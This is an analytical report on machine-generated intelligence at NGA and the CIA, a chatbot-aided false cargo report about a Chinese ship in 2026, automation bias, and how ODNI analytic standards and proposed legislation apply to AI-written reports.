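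Answering a question about Gaza in 2024, Whitworth mentioned a product that had at first taken about 600 staff hours. Computer vision and better record-keeping had cut this to about 200, which is still five weeks' work for one person.

### NGA's programme in 2026

Whitworth's successor, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, took over in November 2025 and has been more careful in her wording. Bredenkamp (2026) testified to a congressional subcommittee on 16 April, a week after Ellis's speech, that the agency's data intake would more than triple by fiscal year 2032. She said computer vision detected objects automatically, which allowed analysts to "rapidly triage, exploit and disseminate intelligence". She thus described analysts as doing the exploiting and disseminating, both of which can be assigned to a machine under Whitworth's matrix.

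Three weeks later she announced a forthcoming "blueprint for becoming an AI first organization". Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026) quotes her saying that AI "does not replace human judgment" and that humans would remain in the loop "on decisions that matter the most". Via Satellite's *Enabled by AI, NGA Director Focused on Mission, Transformation, and Workforce* (2026) adds that the blueprint was to cover the whole intelligence cycle and the governance of AI. NGA could keep her promise and still release routine counts automatically, since releasing a count of moored ships is rarely one of the decisions that matter most.

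NGA also shrank from nearly 16,000 staff in 2024 to about 14,500 by June 2026, according to Nextgov's *Want to join NGA?* (2026). Every employee now has to take AI training, and a deputy director there has expressed fear that people will lose their skills by relying too much on AI. Whitworth's safeguard relied on veterans who could see that a model had gone wrong, and an analyst who has spent her career approving the software's ship counts may not develop that ability.

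The label is now rarely mentioned in public. ExecutiveGov mentioned it in the summer of 2026, but only as something NGA had introduced the year before. No official appears to have said since then how many products carry it or whether the matrix has changed. There is also no sign that the agency has dropped the label.

### An earlier report without human involvement?

Applying the six production stages to a page that software both interprets and releases gives the following division:

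| Stage | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People, who decide in advance which places and objects to watch |
| Selecting sources | People, with software helping to schedule the satellites |
| Extracting information | The vision model |
| Forming the judgement | The vision model, on what each object is |
| Drafting the text | Software filling in a template |
| Reviewing and releasing | Software, with no human review |

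On this evidence, NGA has a good claim to have been first. A page that reads "eleven vessels at anchor" is a raw intelligence report. NGA's product had readers outside the agency, and nobody has established that the CIA's report did. Reporters also quoted Whitworth's description directly, but not Ellis's.

Such a page contains some judgement, such as deciding that a smudge 14 pixels wide is a patrol boat rather than a trawler. Whitworth has called telling an enemy from a non-enemy one of the hardest things in targeting. A commander may need only that identification from the page.

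It is a narrow kind of judgement, however. Even with better ship counts, choosing between the dredging story and the navy story takes a written argument that weighs the image against the newspaper and the clerk's message. NGA does produce such work. Late in 2025, China reported that debris had struck its space station, and NGA confirmed this within hours from commercial imagery. Bredenkamp credited a commercial analytics contract for the speed and did not say that a machine had reached the conclusion.

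If a filled-in template counts as a report made without human involvement, then the "automatic findings and text" that NGA's software was producing years earlier might count too, and the 2025 reports would not be the first. Whitworth seems to have recognized this. He called the practice of labelling and releasing such products "new and different", without claiming that no machine had made one before, and suggested that NGA was the first American intelligence agency to label them routinely.

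Semafor's description of the CIA report as "the first intelligence report" written without humans is therefore wrong, at least if raw reports count, because NGA's products came earlier. The report may still have been the CIA's own first. If the CIA's software only put one agent's information into a standard format, it did something close to what NGA was already doing with images, although mistakes are harder to spot in language. If it weighed several sources and argued for a conclusion, it did more than anything Whitworth described in June 2025.

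NGA was already developing software that might do this. In his May 2025 keynote, Whitworth said the agency was starting to train the best commercial models on its own past reporting and was running at least three tests of multimodal models, which handle both images and text. Another tool, Analyst Assisted Safety of Navigation, collected commercial images, official notices, maritime periodicals and port websites to assess the condition of harbours. At the closed port, it could have matched the empty berths with the dredging announcement, but it would have had no information about the clerk. The tool had cut the time needed to prepare data by 90%, but analysts still decided what the data meant.

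## The false report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report had wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. A military analyst had produced the report with a chatbot. NGA lets software send out ship counts that nobody has looked at, but this mistake reached the forces even though a person had asked the chatbot the question and circulated the report.

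Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the story for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their account relies on anonymous sources, and later coverage mostly repeats it, so the many articles about the ship rest mostly on one report.

### From a cargo manifest to a circulated report

According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which retells CNN's account in detail, the analyst entered intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of goods it was carrying, into a chatbot. That intelligence came from Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters in Hawaii. Ynet places the analyst at the parent organisation, Special Operations Command, but three senators later attributed the report to the Pacific headquarters.

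Nobody has published the question the analyst typed, and its wording could matter a good deal. Asking "Could this cargo be for a nuclear weapons programme?" encourages a yes, unlike an open question such as "What is this cargo?"

The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. CNN could not establish whether the tool was a commercial product or a government system. It was probably a government system or a commercial model installed on a secret network, because the signals intelligence came from government databases that a public chatbot cannot search. Otherwise, the analyst must have pasted secret material into a public chatbot, which would itself have been a serious breach. The type of tool may make little difference to reliability, since a former senior official told CNN that internal government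 tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

CNN also could not find out what the ship was carrying. The chatbot may have misidentified the cargo, or identified it correctly but misstated its purpose.

In an invented example of the second kind of mistake, the manifest lists forty vacuum pumps, which both food factories and uranium enrichment plants use. The chatbot finds a public article about pumps in enrichment plants and an intercepted call in which someone at the shipping company mentions a customer in Iran. It then writes that the ship is carrying pumps for a nuclear weapons programme. The manifest, the article and the call are all genuine and only the connection between them is false, so an analyst who just checked that each source existed would miss the mistake.

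Next, the analyst had AI rewrite these findings in the format of a standard intelligence report, and sent it out to readers in the military. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that this format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

Formatting may have done much of the damage. In the pump example, the chatbot might first have written that the pumps "could be consistent with" enrichment, and the formatted version might have become "vessel transporting enrichment components". Anyone reading a chatbot's answer on a screen knows where it came from, but a reader of the formatted version could not tell whether the claim came from an agent, an intercept or a model's guess. Nobody has said whether the real report lost a caveat in this way.

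### Preparations to board

Four sources told CNN that the report caused immediate alarm and that the military made plans to intercept the ship. Fewer sources gave each of the other details, according to the passages reprinted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two of the four said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and a third source said military planes were already in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", a phrase many headlines used.

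That phrase is a guess about what China would have done. American forces might have boarded the ship, found harmless cargo and let it go, and Beijing might have done no more than protest angrily. But an armed boarding based on a false accusation of nuclear smuggling, during another war, could clearly have gone much worse.

Just before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely and found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The military called the operation off. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with the discovery, but this appears to be a misreading. According to CNN, the analyst wrote the report and other officials found the error.

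None of the accounts explains why those officials checked the underlying intelligence, which is probably the most important missing fact about the episode. If staff always check it before a boarding, the military's procedures worked, although very late. If one officer happened to have doubts, the outcome depended on luck, and the next false report might not be caught.

### Official silence and a request for an inquiry

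Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to AFP, according to the agency's report in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Silence about a secret operation is normal, so it is weak evidence either way.

The sources' motives are also unknown. CNN published the story six days before Chinese President Xi Jinping was due in Washington for talks expected to cover AI, and an official who wanted tighter rules would have had good reason to call a reporter that week. Still, four people agreed on the outline, and they described an embarrassing failure in enough detail that the Pentagon could have denied it if it were false.

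Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. They asked them to give inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, unrestricted access to examine the episode, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). The senators referred cautiously to "a public report" and a "potential AI-hallucination". Their letter cites press coverage rather than new evidence, so it is not a second source for the episode.

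In the same letter, the senators also cited a strike at Minab in Iran, in which an AI targeting platform had reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. Newer data might have prevented the mistake they described, but it would not have helped with the ship if the chatbot drew a false conclusion from accurate documents, as in the pump example.

### How the error got through each stage

| Stage | What reportedly happened |
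|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The analyst asked about the ship's manifest |
| Selecting sources | The analyst supplied the manifest intelligence, and the chatbot added open-source material and signals intelligence |
| Extracting information | The chatbot misidentified the cargo |
| Forming the judgement | The chatbot linked the cargo to nuclear weapons, and the analyst accepted this |
| Drafting the text | AI put the findings into the standard format |
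| Reviewing and releasing | The analyst circulated the report, and officials found the error later |

CNN said the report was made "with the help of AI," which is accurate but understated. If the table is right, software produced the conclusion and much of the text, so the report was also machine-generated.

The worst confusion was between evidence and inference, which US sourcing rules require analysts to keep apart. A manifest entry is evidence of what a ship is carrying, but the claim that the goods are meant for a weapons programme is an inference that needs an argument. The chatbot's inference seems to have reached commanders as a fact about the cargo. Their response was then fairly reasonable, because a government at war with Iran would want to stop a shipment of nuclear components in the region.

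Everyone involved could also assume that someone else had checked the information. The analyst may have trusted the software to read the databases correctly, and the commanders may have trusted the analyst to have read the manifest. The published accounts mention no supervisor or second analyst who reviewed the report before it went out. If someone did review it but saw only the formatted page, they were unlikely to notice that the cargo was wrong. Officials discovered that AI was involved only when they investigated further, so the report probably carried no clear notice of the kind NGA puts on its machine-made products.

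The analyst worked in an organisation that wanted people to adopt these tools quickly. In January, Hegseth announced a strategy to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", and the accompanying memo promised all three million of the Pentagon's civilian and military staff direct access to leading AI models. The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable and its users to exercise appropriate judgement. But according to Schuler, CNN found that different organisations followed different safety procedures and that there was no single standard for verifying information from AI. Requiring a second person to open the sources before release would have added a bureaucratic barrier, but it might have helped in this case.

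### Automation bias

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It can lead someone to act on a wrong answer, as the analyst apparently did, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Researchers measure automation bias by comparing people's answers with and without the machine's advice on the questions the machine gets wrong. Suppose an analyst working alone identifies 80 of 100 cargoes correctly, and a program identifies 90. Of the ten the program gets wrong, she would have got eight right by herself, but after seeing its answers she gets only five, and those three extra errors are the automation bias. On the 90 cargoes the program gets right, her score rises from 72 to 88, so her total improves from 80 to 93. An agency that looked only at the totals would correctly conclude that the program helps, but it would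 not notice that the analyst had become worse at catching the program's mistakes.

In January 2026, researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results or applying their own judgement. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reports that these users relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper published in February found that ordinary conversations with a popular chatbot affected people much as confirming evidence would, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth". The Princeton finding is more worrying for an analyst who already suspects a ship, because she may become surer of her suspicion without learning anything about the cargo.

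Experts seldom noticed invented citations unprompted in the tests, though intelligence analysts' training might make them less likely than most chatbot users to accept AI errors. Analysts quoted in Futurism's *Moral Hazard* expect a similar problem among commanders and weapons operators. They are generally supposed to verify AI-generated targets independently, but may become "too willing to defer to algorithmic recommendations".

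Simple arithmetic shows how much the habit of checking matters:

errors released = machine errors × (1 − share of answers checked × share of errors a check catches)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a chatbot gets the cargo wrong in 50 of every 1,000 reports, and that an analyst who checks a report against the manifest catches 90% of the errors. Five errors get through if she checks every report, and 41 if she checks one in five. In both cases, an official could say that a human had approved all 1,000 reports.

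A better chatbot does not necessarily solve the problem, because the analyst may check it less. Suppose a new version makes only ten errors, and the analyst trusts it enough to open only one manifest in fifty. Nearly all ten errors get through, twice as many as when she was carefully checking a much worse program. The formula applies only if she picks which answers to check at random, so she could do better by always checking the most alarming ones, such as a claim that a Chinese ship is carrying nuclear components.

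Automation bias is the most likely explanation for the false report about the ship, but nobody has established it. The analyst may instead have had minutes rather than hours, or may have opened the manifest but lacked the technical knowledge to see that the chatbot was wrong. The military would need to allow more time in the first case and bring in an engineer in the second, because a warning against trusting chatbots would not fix either problem.

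### Lessons for the CIA's report

The ship report circulated in the same season as Ellis's announcement, but no source connects the two. A special operations analyst wrote it, not the CIA, and nobody outside knows whether the two organisations used similar software. Their procedures probably differ too. A finished CIA assessment normally passes several reviewers, and a weapons engineer among them might have asked exactly what the goods were. The ship report seems to have gone from one analyst to readers across the military. The false report is therefore a poor guide to the CIA's work.

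However, the CIA's extra reviewers would help only if they read the manifest. If the agency's AI-written report was raw intelligence, it may also have been reviewed by fewer people than a finished assessment is.

The episode casts more doubt on officials' assurances than on any particular system. Ellis promised that people would make the key decisions, but on CNN's account, people also made all the key decisions about the ship. An analyst decided to circulate the report, and officers decided to send up aircraft. Both decisions relied on a false description of the cargo. The promise would offer much protection only if it covered what people check before they decide.

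But people also stopped the operation. If software had run all six stages and sent its result directly to the forces at sea, there might have been no official to recheck the evidence. The case is a poor argument for removing people from the process, although it shows that including them doesn't guarantee accuracy.

It also doesn't show how often such reports are wrong. People misread cargo lists long before chatbots existed, and an analyst working without one might have made the same mistake. To judge whether AI has made these errors more common, an outsider would need to know how many reports the military's analysts wrote with and without chatbots that spring, and how many of each were false.

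## What analytic standards demand of a report with no human author

The report about the Chinese ship presented a chatbot's inference as a fact about the cargo. Intelligence Community Directive 203 forbids this in any analysis by the 18 US intelligence agencies. The directive is older than chatbots and does not mention AI, and much of it is written for human analysts.

The analytic standards govern analytic products, which roughly means finished intelligence. A page that relays one agent's message or counts the ships in one image falls largely outside them. If the CIA's April report was raw intelligence, few of these standards applied to it.

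### Directive 203

The standards exist because of a faulty report written by people, the 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. An Estimate is a formal joint assessment by US intelligence agencies. Congress responded in 2004 with a law that required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to put someone in charge of the quality of finished analysis. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024), a study for Harvard's Belfer Center, traces the directive back to that law.

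ODNI issued the first version of the directive in June 2007. The current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), has had two technical amendments. One strengthened the role of the ombuds, an official who hears complaints about biased or politicised analysis. This amendment is dated 21 January 2022, which must be a mistake because it cites a memorandum from August 2022. McMahon gives the date as 21 December. The other amendment is undated and requires annual training for analysts. The directive was still on ODNI's official list in April 2026.

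It sets five analytic standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, and based on all available sources of intelligence. The fifth standard is that it must follow nine more detailed rules, the tradecraft standards. For the closed port, they would mean roughly this:

| Tradecraft standard | What a report on the port would need |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe the quality and credibility of sources | How the clerk knows what he reports |
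| 2. Express and explain uncertainty | How likely the military explanation is, and why the analyst is not surer |
| 3. Separate intelligence from assumptions and judgements | What the clerk said, kept apart from what the analyst concludes |
| 4. Analyse alternatives | The case for genuine dredging |
| 5. Show relevance and implications | What a military closure would mean for the United States |
| 6. Argue clearly and logically | The conclusion first, including the evidence against it |
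| 7. Explain change or consistency | Whether the agency's view differs from last week's |
| 8. Make accurate judgements | The most precise conclusion the evidence allows |
| 9. Use visual information where appropriate | Perhaps the image of the empty berths |

A language model can imitate all of this. Each agency must regularly grade its products against these standards, and a grader may reward the imitation. McMahon, citing the researcher Welton Chang, notes that following the standards is different from being right. A report can describe its sources, give a probability and reject an alternative, and still be wrong about the port.

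The directive does not require a person to write each product or approve it before release. The head of each agency must ensure that its products meet the standards, so the CIA's director would be responsible for a machine-written assessment that no analyst had worked on. But under the eighth standard, the message a reader receives should be "the one the analyst intended to send", and a report produced entirely by software has no such analyst.

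### Rules on AI-generated analysis

A separate ODNI directive, number 505, *Artificial Intelligence*, has no date in its public text, but it implements a presidential memorandum of 24 October 2024, so it probably comes from the last months of the Biden administration. Under it, staff "shall remain responsible and accountable" for analysis that draws on AI and must be able to challenge and reject what the software produces. Agencies must also tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced data, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. NGA's border for machine-made products is one way to tell them.

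The directive has broad exemptions. It does not apply when an agency is only testing a product it may buy, so if the CIA's report came out of such a test, the agency had no duty under the directive to notify readers. Most of the directive also does not cover free public chatbots that staff use lawfully, unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who used one to summarise foreign newspapers would not have to notify readers under this rule, although the summary could contain the same errors.

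It is unclear how closely the agencies still follow directive 505. The directive puts a chief AI officer for all 18 agencies in charge, but in July Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether anyone was doing the job. The House intelligence bill would write the post into law.

The Senate's version would do more about analysis. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), it would put Directive 203 into law and order a review of how agencies label intelligence that AI has generated or modified. It would also require the Director of National Intelligence to tell Congress about any novel use of AI before deployment. If that rule had existed a year earlier, the intelligence committees might have learned about the CIA's report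 before Ellis announced it.

*Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, describes one of his amendments as ensuring that all outputs from an AI system are clearly marked. But the committee's summary mentions a labelling policy only for outputs that help develop or inform lethal targeting. Boarding a ship is not obviously lethal targeting, so that policy might not have required a label on the false report about the Chinese cargo.

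In the bill text from the U.S. Congress, most of the standards apply to "any all-source intelligence product", but the duty to be objective applies to "an analyst". If software wrote a report alone, the report would still have to describe its sources, but it is unclear who would have to be objective. The drafters probably copied the directive's wording without considering reports written by software.

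The bill would also require every all-source product to include a section explaining its handling of sources, uncertainty, assumptions and alternatives, and any change from earlier analysis. It would exempt products of fewer than 300 words and those written for the President's Daily Brief. A 250-word machine-written page about the port would therefore not need this section, and neither would the version written for the president's brief. The bill does not appear to have become law yet.

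### Describing the sources

Suppose a language model reads the port file and writes this sentence:

> Reliable sources confirm with high confidence that the navy has very likely closed the port to ship weapons, and that the dredging announcement is false.

It reads like an intelligence report, but it breaks four of the five tradecraft standards that the Senate bill would require agencies to explain in most products, all except the one on changes from earlier analysis.

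The opening phrase, "reliable sources", is a poor description. Only the clerk mentions the navy, and he deserves more trust on the berth schedule, which he sees every day, than on the army trucks. ODNI says a source description can cover factors such as access, motivation, possible bias, expertise, the age of the information and the chance of deliberate deception.

A model can describe a source well if the file already contains a good description. If the case officer noted that the clerk had not seen the trucks himself, the model only has to repeat it. But if the search misses that note, the model gets the message without the warning, and it may call the source reliable because "reliable sources" is a common phrase.

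A reviewer can catch this only by comparing the description with the clerk's file, not with the rest of the report, which the model also wrote.

The first standard also covers methodologies. McMahon suggests that this could include a note on AI's part in a report, but he warns that the analyst may not know where software was involved. If a program translated the newspaper item before she opened it, she could honestly write that she had used no AI. An ODNI standard signed in December 2024 addresses part of this problem. Federal News Network reported that it sets out how agencies must cite public and commercial information, including services that run on AI. Such a citation shows that software was involved, but the reader still needs the documents the software based its answer on.

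### Expressing uncertainty

Directive 203 gives analysts two sets of words for probability, and strongly encourages them not to mix the sets:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
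| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The scale has no words for 0% or 100%. It is also coarse, since "probably" can mean anything from just over 50% to 80%.

A separate rule forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Likelihood is how probable the event is, and confidence is how well supported the judgement is. After testing a coin thoroughly, for example, someone can have high confidence that the chance of heads is roughly even. The model's sentence breaks the rule by combining "high confidence" with "very likely". A careful analyst could easily break it too, by writing "with moderate confidence" that the navy had "probably" closed the port.

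A program could easily catch that mistake, but establishing whether "very likely" was the right phrase is much harder. The probability a language model assigns to the word "likely" after "very" has no fixed connection with the probability that the navy closed the port.

Counting a model's repeated answers can give a misleading measure of confidence, because every answer comes from the same model and the same documents. A developer might ask the question 100 times and choose the word "likely" because 70 answers name the navy as responsible. If the documents include five planted articles about dredging, every run may be wrong in the same direction, and the agreement will look like strong evidence.

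### Scoring ten forecasts

Nobody can check a probability against a single event. The government either moved military cargo through the port or it didn't, and 70% is compatible with both. A reviewer needs a series of forecasts whose outcomes are known, and can then calculate the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability given, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score. Anyone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

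Suppose the model makes ten forecasts about ports, such as whether one will reopen within a month, and attaches a number to each:

| Wording | Probability | Forecasts | Came true | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 0.90 | 5 | 3 | 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.65 |
| Likely | 0.70 | 3 | 2 | 2 × 0.09 + 1 × 0.49 = 0.67 |
| Very unlikely | 0.10 | 2 | 0 | 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 |

The errors add up to 2.34, so the score is 0.234, hardly better than answering "roughly even chance" ten times. Most of the error comes from two events that the model rated very likely but that didn't happen.

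Only three of the five events the model forecast as very likely happened, or 60%. If an editor had changed those five forecasts to 60%, their errors would have added up to 1.20 instead of 1.65, and the score would have improved to 0.189. The editor could have made this change without learning anything about ports, just by knowing that the model's forecasts are overconfident.

A standard way of splitting the score separates this fault from the model's ability to tell one case from another:

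Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events in each group came true, so smaller is better. Resolution measures how far each group's results differ from the overall rate, and larger is better. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Here the score is 0.047 − 0.063 + 0.250 = 0.234. The editor's change cuts reliability to 0.002 and doesn't change the other two terms.

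Ten forecasts are too few to judge the model. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose 90% forecasts come true nine times in ten over the long run, would miss at least two out of five such forecasts about 8% of the time. An agency would want hundreds, which software can produce in an afternoon. The forecasts have to concern events after the model's training, because otherwise its training data may contain the answers. When the supplier releases a new version, the agency has to run the test again.

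Even a long record leaves some judgments untested. The agency can easily find out whether a port reopened but may never learn why it closed, so a model with a good record on dates may still be poor at judging motives. Choosing easy questions can also produce a good score, which was Tetlock's objection to Policon's 90%. Under the eighth tradecraft standard, products "should not avoid difficult judgments" to reduce the risk of being wrong, but the Brier score doesn't adjust for difficulty.

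### Separating evidence from assumption

The model wrote that the navy closed the port in order to ship weapons. The clerk reported an order and some trucks, but nobody reported weapons or a link between the order and the trucks.

The directive defines an assumption as a supposition "used to frame or support an argument", and a judgement as a conclusion based on intelligence, analysis and assumptions. Analysts must state an assumption when the argument depends on it and explain what follows if it is wrong. The link between the order and the trucks is such an assumption here. If the trucks came for some other reason, most of the argument that the cargo was military fails.

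McMahon, a senior government analyst, sets out what a tool would have to do to meet this standard. In his example, a surveillance team watches an espionage suspect drive through stop lights, go the wrong way down a one-way street and pull over. The tool should report those actions, not just write that he drove "evasively", which is already an interpretation. If it suggests that he was trying to shake off surveillance, it must cite a source on how people do that. If a later report shows that somebody else was driving, it must revise its conclusion.

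McMahon chose this standard and the one on alternatives because a simple tool and a sample set of documents would be enough to test them, but his study reports no results. In tests by Solopova and colleagues, models did worst on questions about inference and risk, so a tool that quotes accurately may still fail this standard.

An agency can instruct a model to put evidence, assumptions and judgements under separate headings, and the model will usually do so. But it generates these sections the same way it generates any other text, so the list of assumptions may leave out one that the conclusion depended on.

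A reviewer can test this by deleting the clerk's message from the file and running the model again. If the conclusion is still that the navy was responsible, it did not depend on the message, even if the first page cited it. She should repeat the test several times because the model's answers vary from run to run. The test works only if the agency has kept the exact files and model version. A supervisor can't do the same with a human analyst, who can't forget the message after reading it.

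### Considering alternatives

The model's sentence ends with the claim that the dredging announcement is false, which would rule out the only innocent explanation in the file. No evidence supports that claim, and the port authority's advertisement for a dredging contractor last autumn counts against it.

The fourth standard calls for a "systematic evaluation of differing hypotheses". McMahon takes this to mean that a tool must offer plausible alternatives, state the assumptions behind each one and explain why it is less persuasive than the main conclusion. Language models easily produce lists of alternatives, but a list of five can look thorough and still contain four explanations that nobody believed and one weak paragraph on the explanation that mattered.

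Some arithmetic shows what a real evaluation involves. For two competing explanations, Bayes' rule gives:

odds after the evidence = odds before × ratio for each piece of evidence

Each ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if the closure is military, divided by its probability if the dredging is genuine. The pieces of evidence must be independent of one another. Suppose, with invented figures, that the odds of a military closure start at 1 to 3, because ports mostly close for ordinary reasons. The absence of a dredger in Tuesday's image is 2.5 times as probable if the closure is military as if the dredging is genuine, the clerk's message is four times as probable, and the tender is half as probable.

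The odds become 1 × 2.5 × 4 × 0.5 to 3, or 5 to 3, which is a probability of about 63%, or "likely" on the directive's scale. Without the clerk's message, the probability is 29%, or "unlikely". If his message counts for half as much, it is 45%, at the bottom of "roughly even chance". The choice between the two explanations therefore depends largely on how much the clerk knows, and a collector could ask him.

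A language model does no such calculation unless someone tells it to, and its ratios would be guesses, as an analyst's would be. But a reviewer can dispute a ratio much more easily than a bare statement such as "the dredging announcement is false", just as she could dispute the navy's salience in Policon.

She can also reverse the question in a separate run, telling the model that the analyst favours the dredging explanation and asking for an assessment. If the model then rates dredging very likely on the same evidence, the stated confidence came from the instruction.

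A version of the judgement that meets all four demands might read:

> A source with daily access to the berth schedule reports that the navy ordered the closure. He also mentions army trucks, which he may not have seen himself. The government has probably closed the port to move military cargo. Confidence in this judgement is low because it depends on one person and assumes that the order and the trucks are connected. Dredging remains a plausible explanation for the closure, since the port authority advertised for a contractor last autumn. Tuesday's image shows no dredger, but if one arrives, dredging will become the better explanation.

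This is longer and duller than the sentence it replaces. A model could have written it as well, so the reviewer still has to open the file.

### How people do against the same standards

If Ratcliffe was right to have 19 CIA products retracted or revised in February 2026, human analysts break these rules too. The CIA published redacted versions of three of them. One from January 2015 covered pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, one from July 2020 argued that pandemic shortages of contraceptives threatened economic development, and one from October 2021 covered women's role in recruiting for violent white extremism.

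The CIA's announcement does not include a sentence-by-sentence review of the products, so it is hard to tell whether the problem was the sourcing, the argument or the choice of subject.

Directive 203 says that analysis must not serve a policy viewpoint, and someone could fairly ask whether the retractions did. The three published products all concern gender, sexuality or contraception, which are disputed in American politics. The president's own advisory board picked out the 19, and his appointees agreed with it. The ombuds exists to hear complaints of this kind, but the announcement doesn't mention any role for that office.

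In the reviewers' defence, the three products come from three different presidencies, including Trump's first, so the review was not simply an attack on one predecessor. An agency can also show bias in its choice of topics, even when every sentence has a good source. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* criticises the directive for putting relevance to decision-makers fifth out of nine, and argues that analysis with no obvious link to current decisions or future threats is useless. But judgements about relevance depend heavily on who is making the decisions, and here a new administration was judging work done for earlier ones.

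The 19 products are a poor measure of how often people fail. The board reviewed "hundreds" of reports, so it rejected almost 10% if it reviewed 200 and about 2% if it reviewed 900. Nobody has said how the board chose which reports to read. It also looked for bias and weak tradecraft rather than conclusions that events had proved wrong, so neither percentage is comparable with a chatbot's error rate.

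In a fair comparison, analysts and software would answer the same questions using the same files, and experienced reviewers would grade the results without any information that identified the author. The forecasts would be scored a year later. No intelligence agency appears to have published such a test.

The retractions also create a practical problem for machine-written analysis. NGA has begun training models on its own past reporting. If the CIA does the same, it will have to decide whether to keep the 19 products in the archive and whether to train the model on the originals or the revisions. The model will reproduce whatever slant that training leaves in it, without disputing the decision as a human analyst might.

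### Who answers for the judgement

One view is that people can delegate judgement to a machine much as they already delegate it to each other. Martin describes intelligence work as a form of delegation in which a president relies on an analyst he has never met, and the analyst relies on a translator and a case officer. If none of them checks everything, it is not obvious why all of them have to be human.

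But this argument holds only under certain conditions. The analyst trusts the translator because other people have checked his work, she knows which languages he speaks and she can stop using him. The equivalents for a model would be a long record of scored forecasts, a defined range of tasks and a way to withdraw it. An agency could probably meet those conditions now for a model that counts ships in clear weather. To meet them for a model that explains why a foreign navy has closed a port, the agency would have to build a record on questions whose answers may stay secret for years.

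Some proposals go further than giving AI a single task. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, would replace the traditional cycle with a real-time exchange in which people and AI work as a team to collect, analyze and disseminate intelligence all at once. It is hard to see when a supervisor would approve the result. If the page on the port changes whenever a new message arrives, there is no final draft to approve, and a policymaker may act on a version that existed for ten minutes.

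The Cipher Brief argues that AI tools make it practical to record every step of an analysis, so that the agency's product becomes a searchable log instead of a finished document. A reader who doubted the conclusion about the navy could look up how the analyst had weighed the dredging. This would be an improvement on a report that doesn't show its reasoning. But if a model writes the log, the explanations in it need the same tests as the model's reports, including the test of deleting the clerk's message.

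McMahon disagrees, arguing that "the human analyst must remain responsible for their assessments". He cites studies of office workers in which AI improved some people's work but made others' worse, and in which many accepted the tool's output in place of their own judgement. He would amend Directive 203 so that analysts who use generative AI must "rely on their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. His rule would exempt the routine software that sorts and translates material. The exemption keeps the rule workable but leaves a good deal of machine influence uncovered.

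He also recommends a "pre-mortem", an exercise in which people imagine that a plan has failed and work out why. One committee would write scenarios in which analysts use an AI tool during a crisis, and another would look for ways the tool could lead them into an intelligence failure.

The word "independent" is the weak point in McMahon's amendment. An analyst who has read the model's draft may believe that she would have reached the same conclusion without it, and neither she nor her supervisor can check. An agency that took the rule seriously would have her write down her own conclusion and probability before opening the draft. This takes time, and the software is usually used to save time.

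Still, McMahon has the better case for finished intelligence as things stand. A policymaker can question an analyst, who can say which parts of the report she doubted and who has a reputation to lose. A model can generate an explanation on request, but the explanation may have little to do with how it reached its answer. Naming an analyst does little good, though, if she approves fifty pages a day, because she will take the blame for mistakes she had no time to find. Her responsibility helps the reader only if she has access to the sources and enough time to read them.

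Directive 505 already supports McMahon's position, since it holds staff accountable for analysis that draws on AI. If it applied to the CIA's April report, at least one officer is answerable for what the software wrote, but the CIA has not said who.
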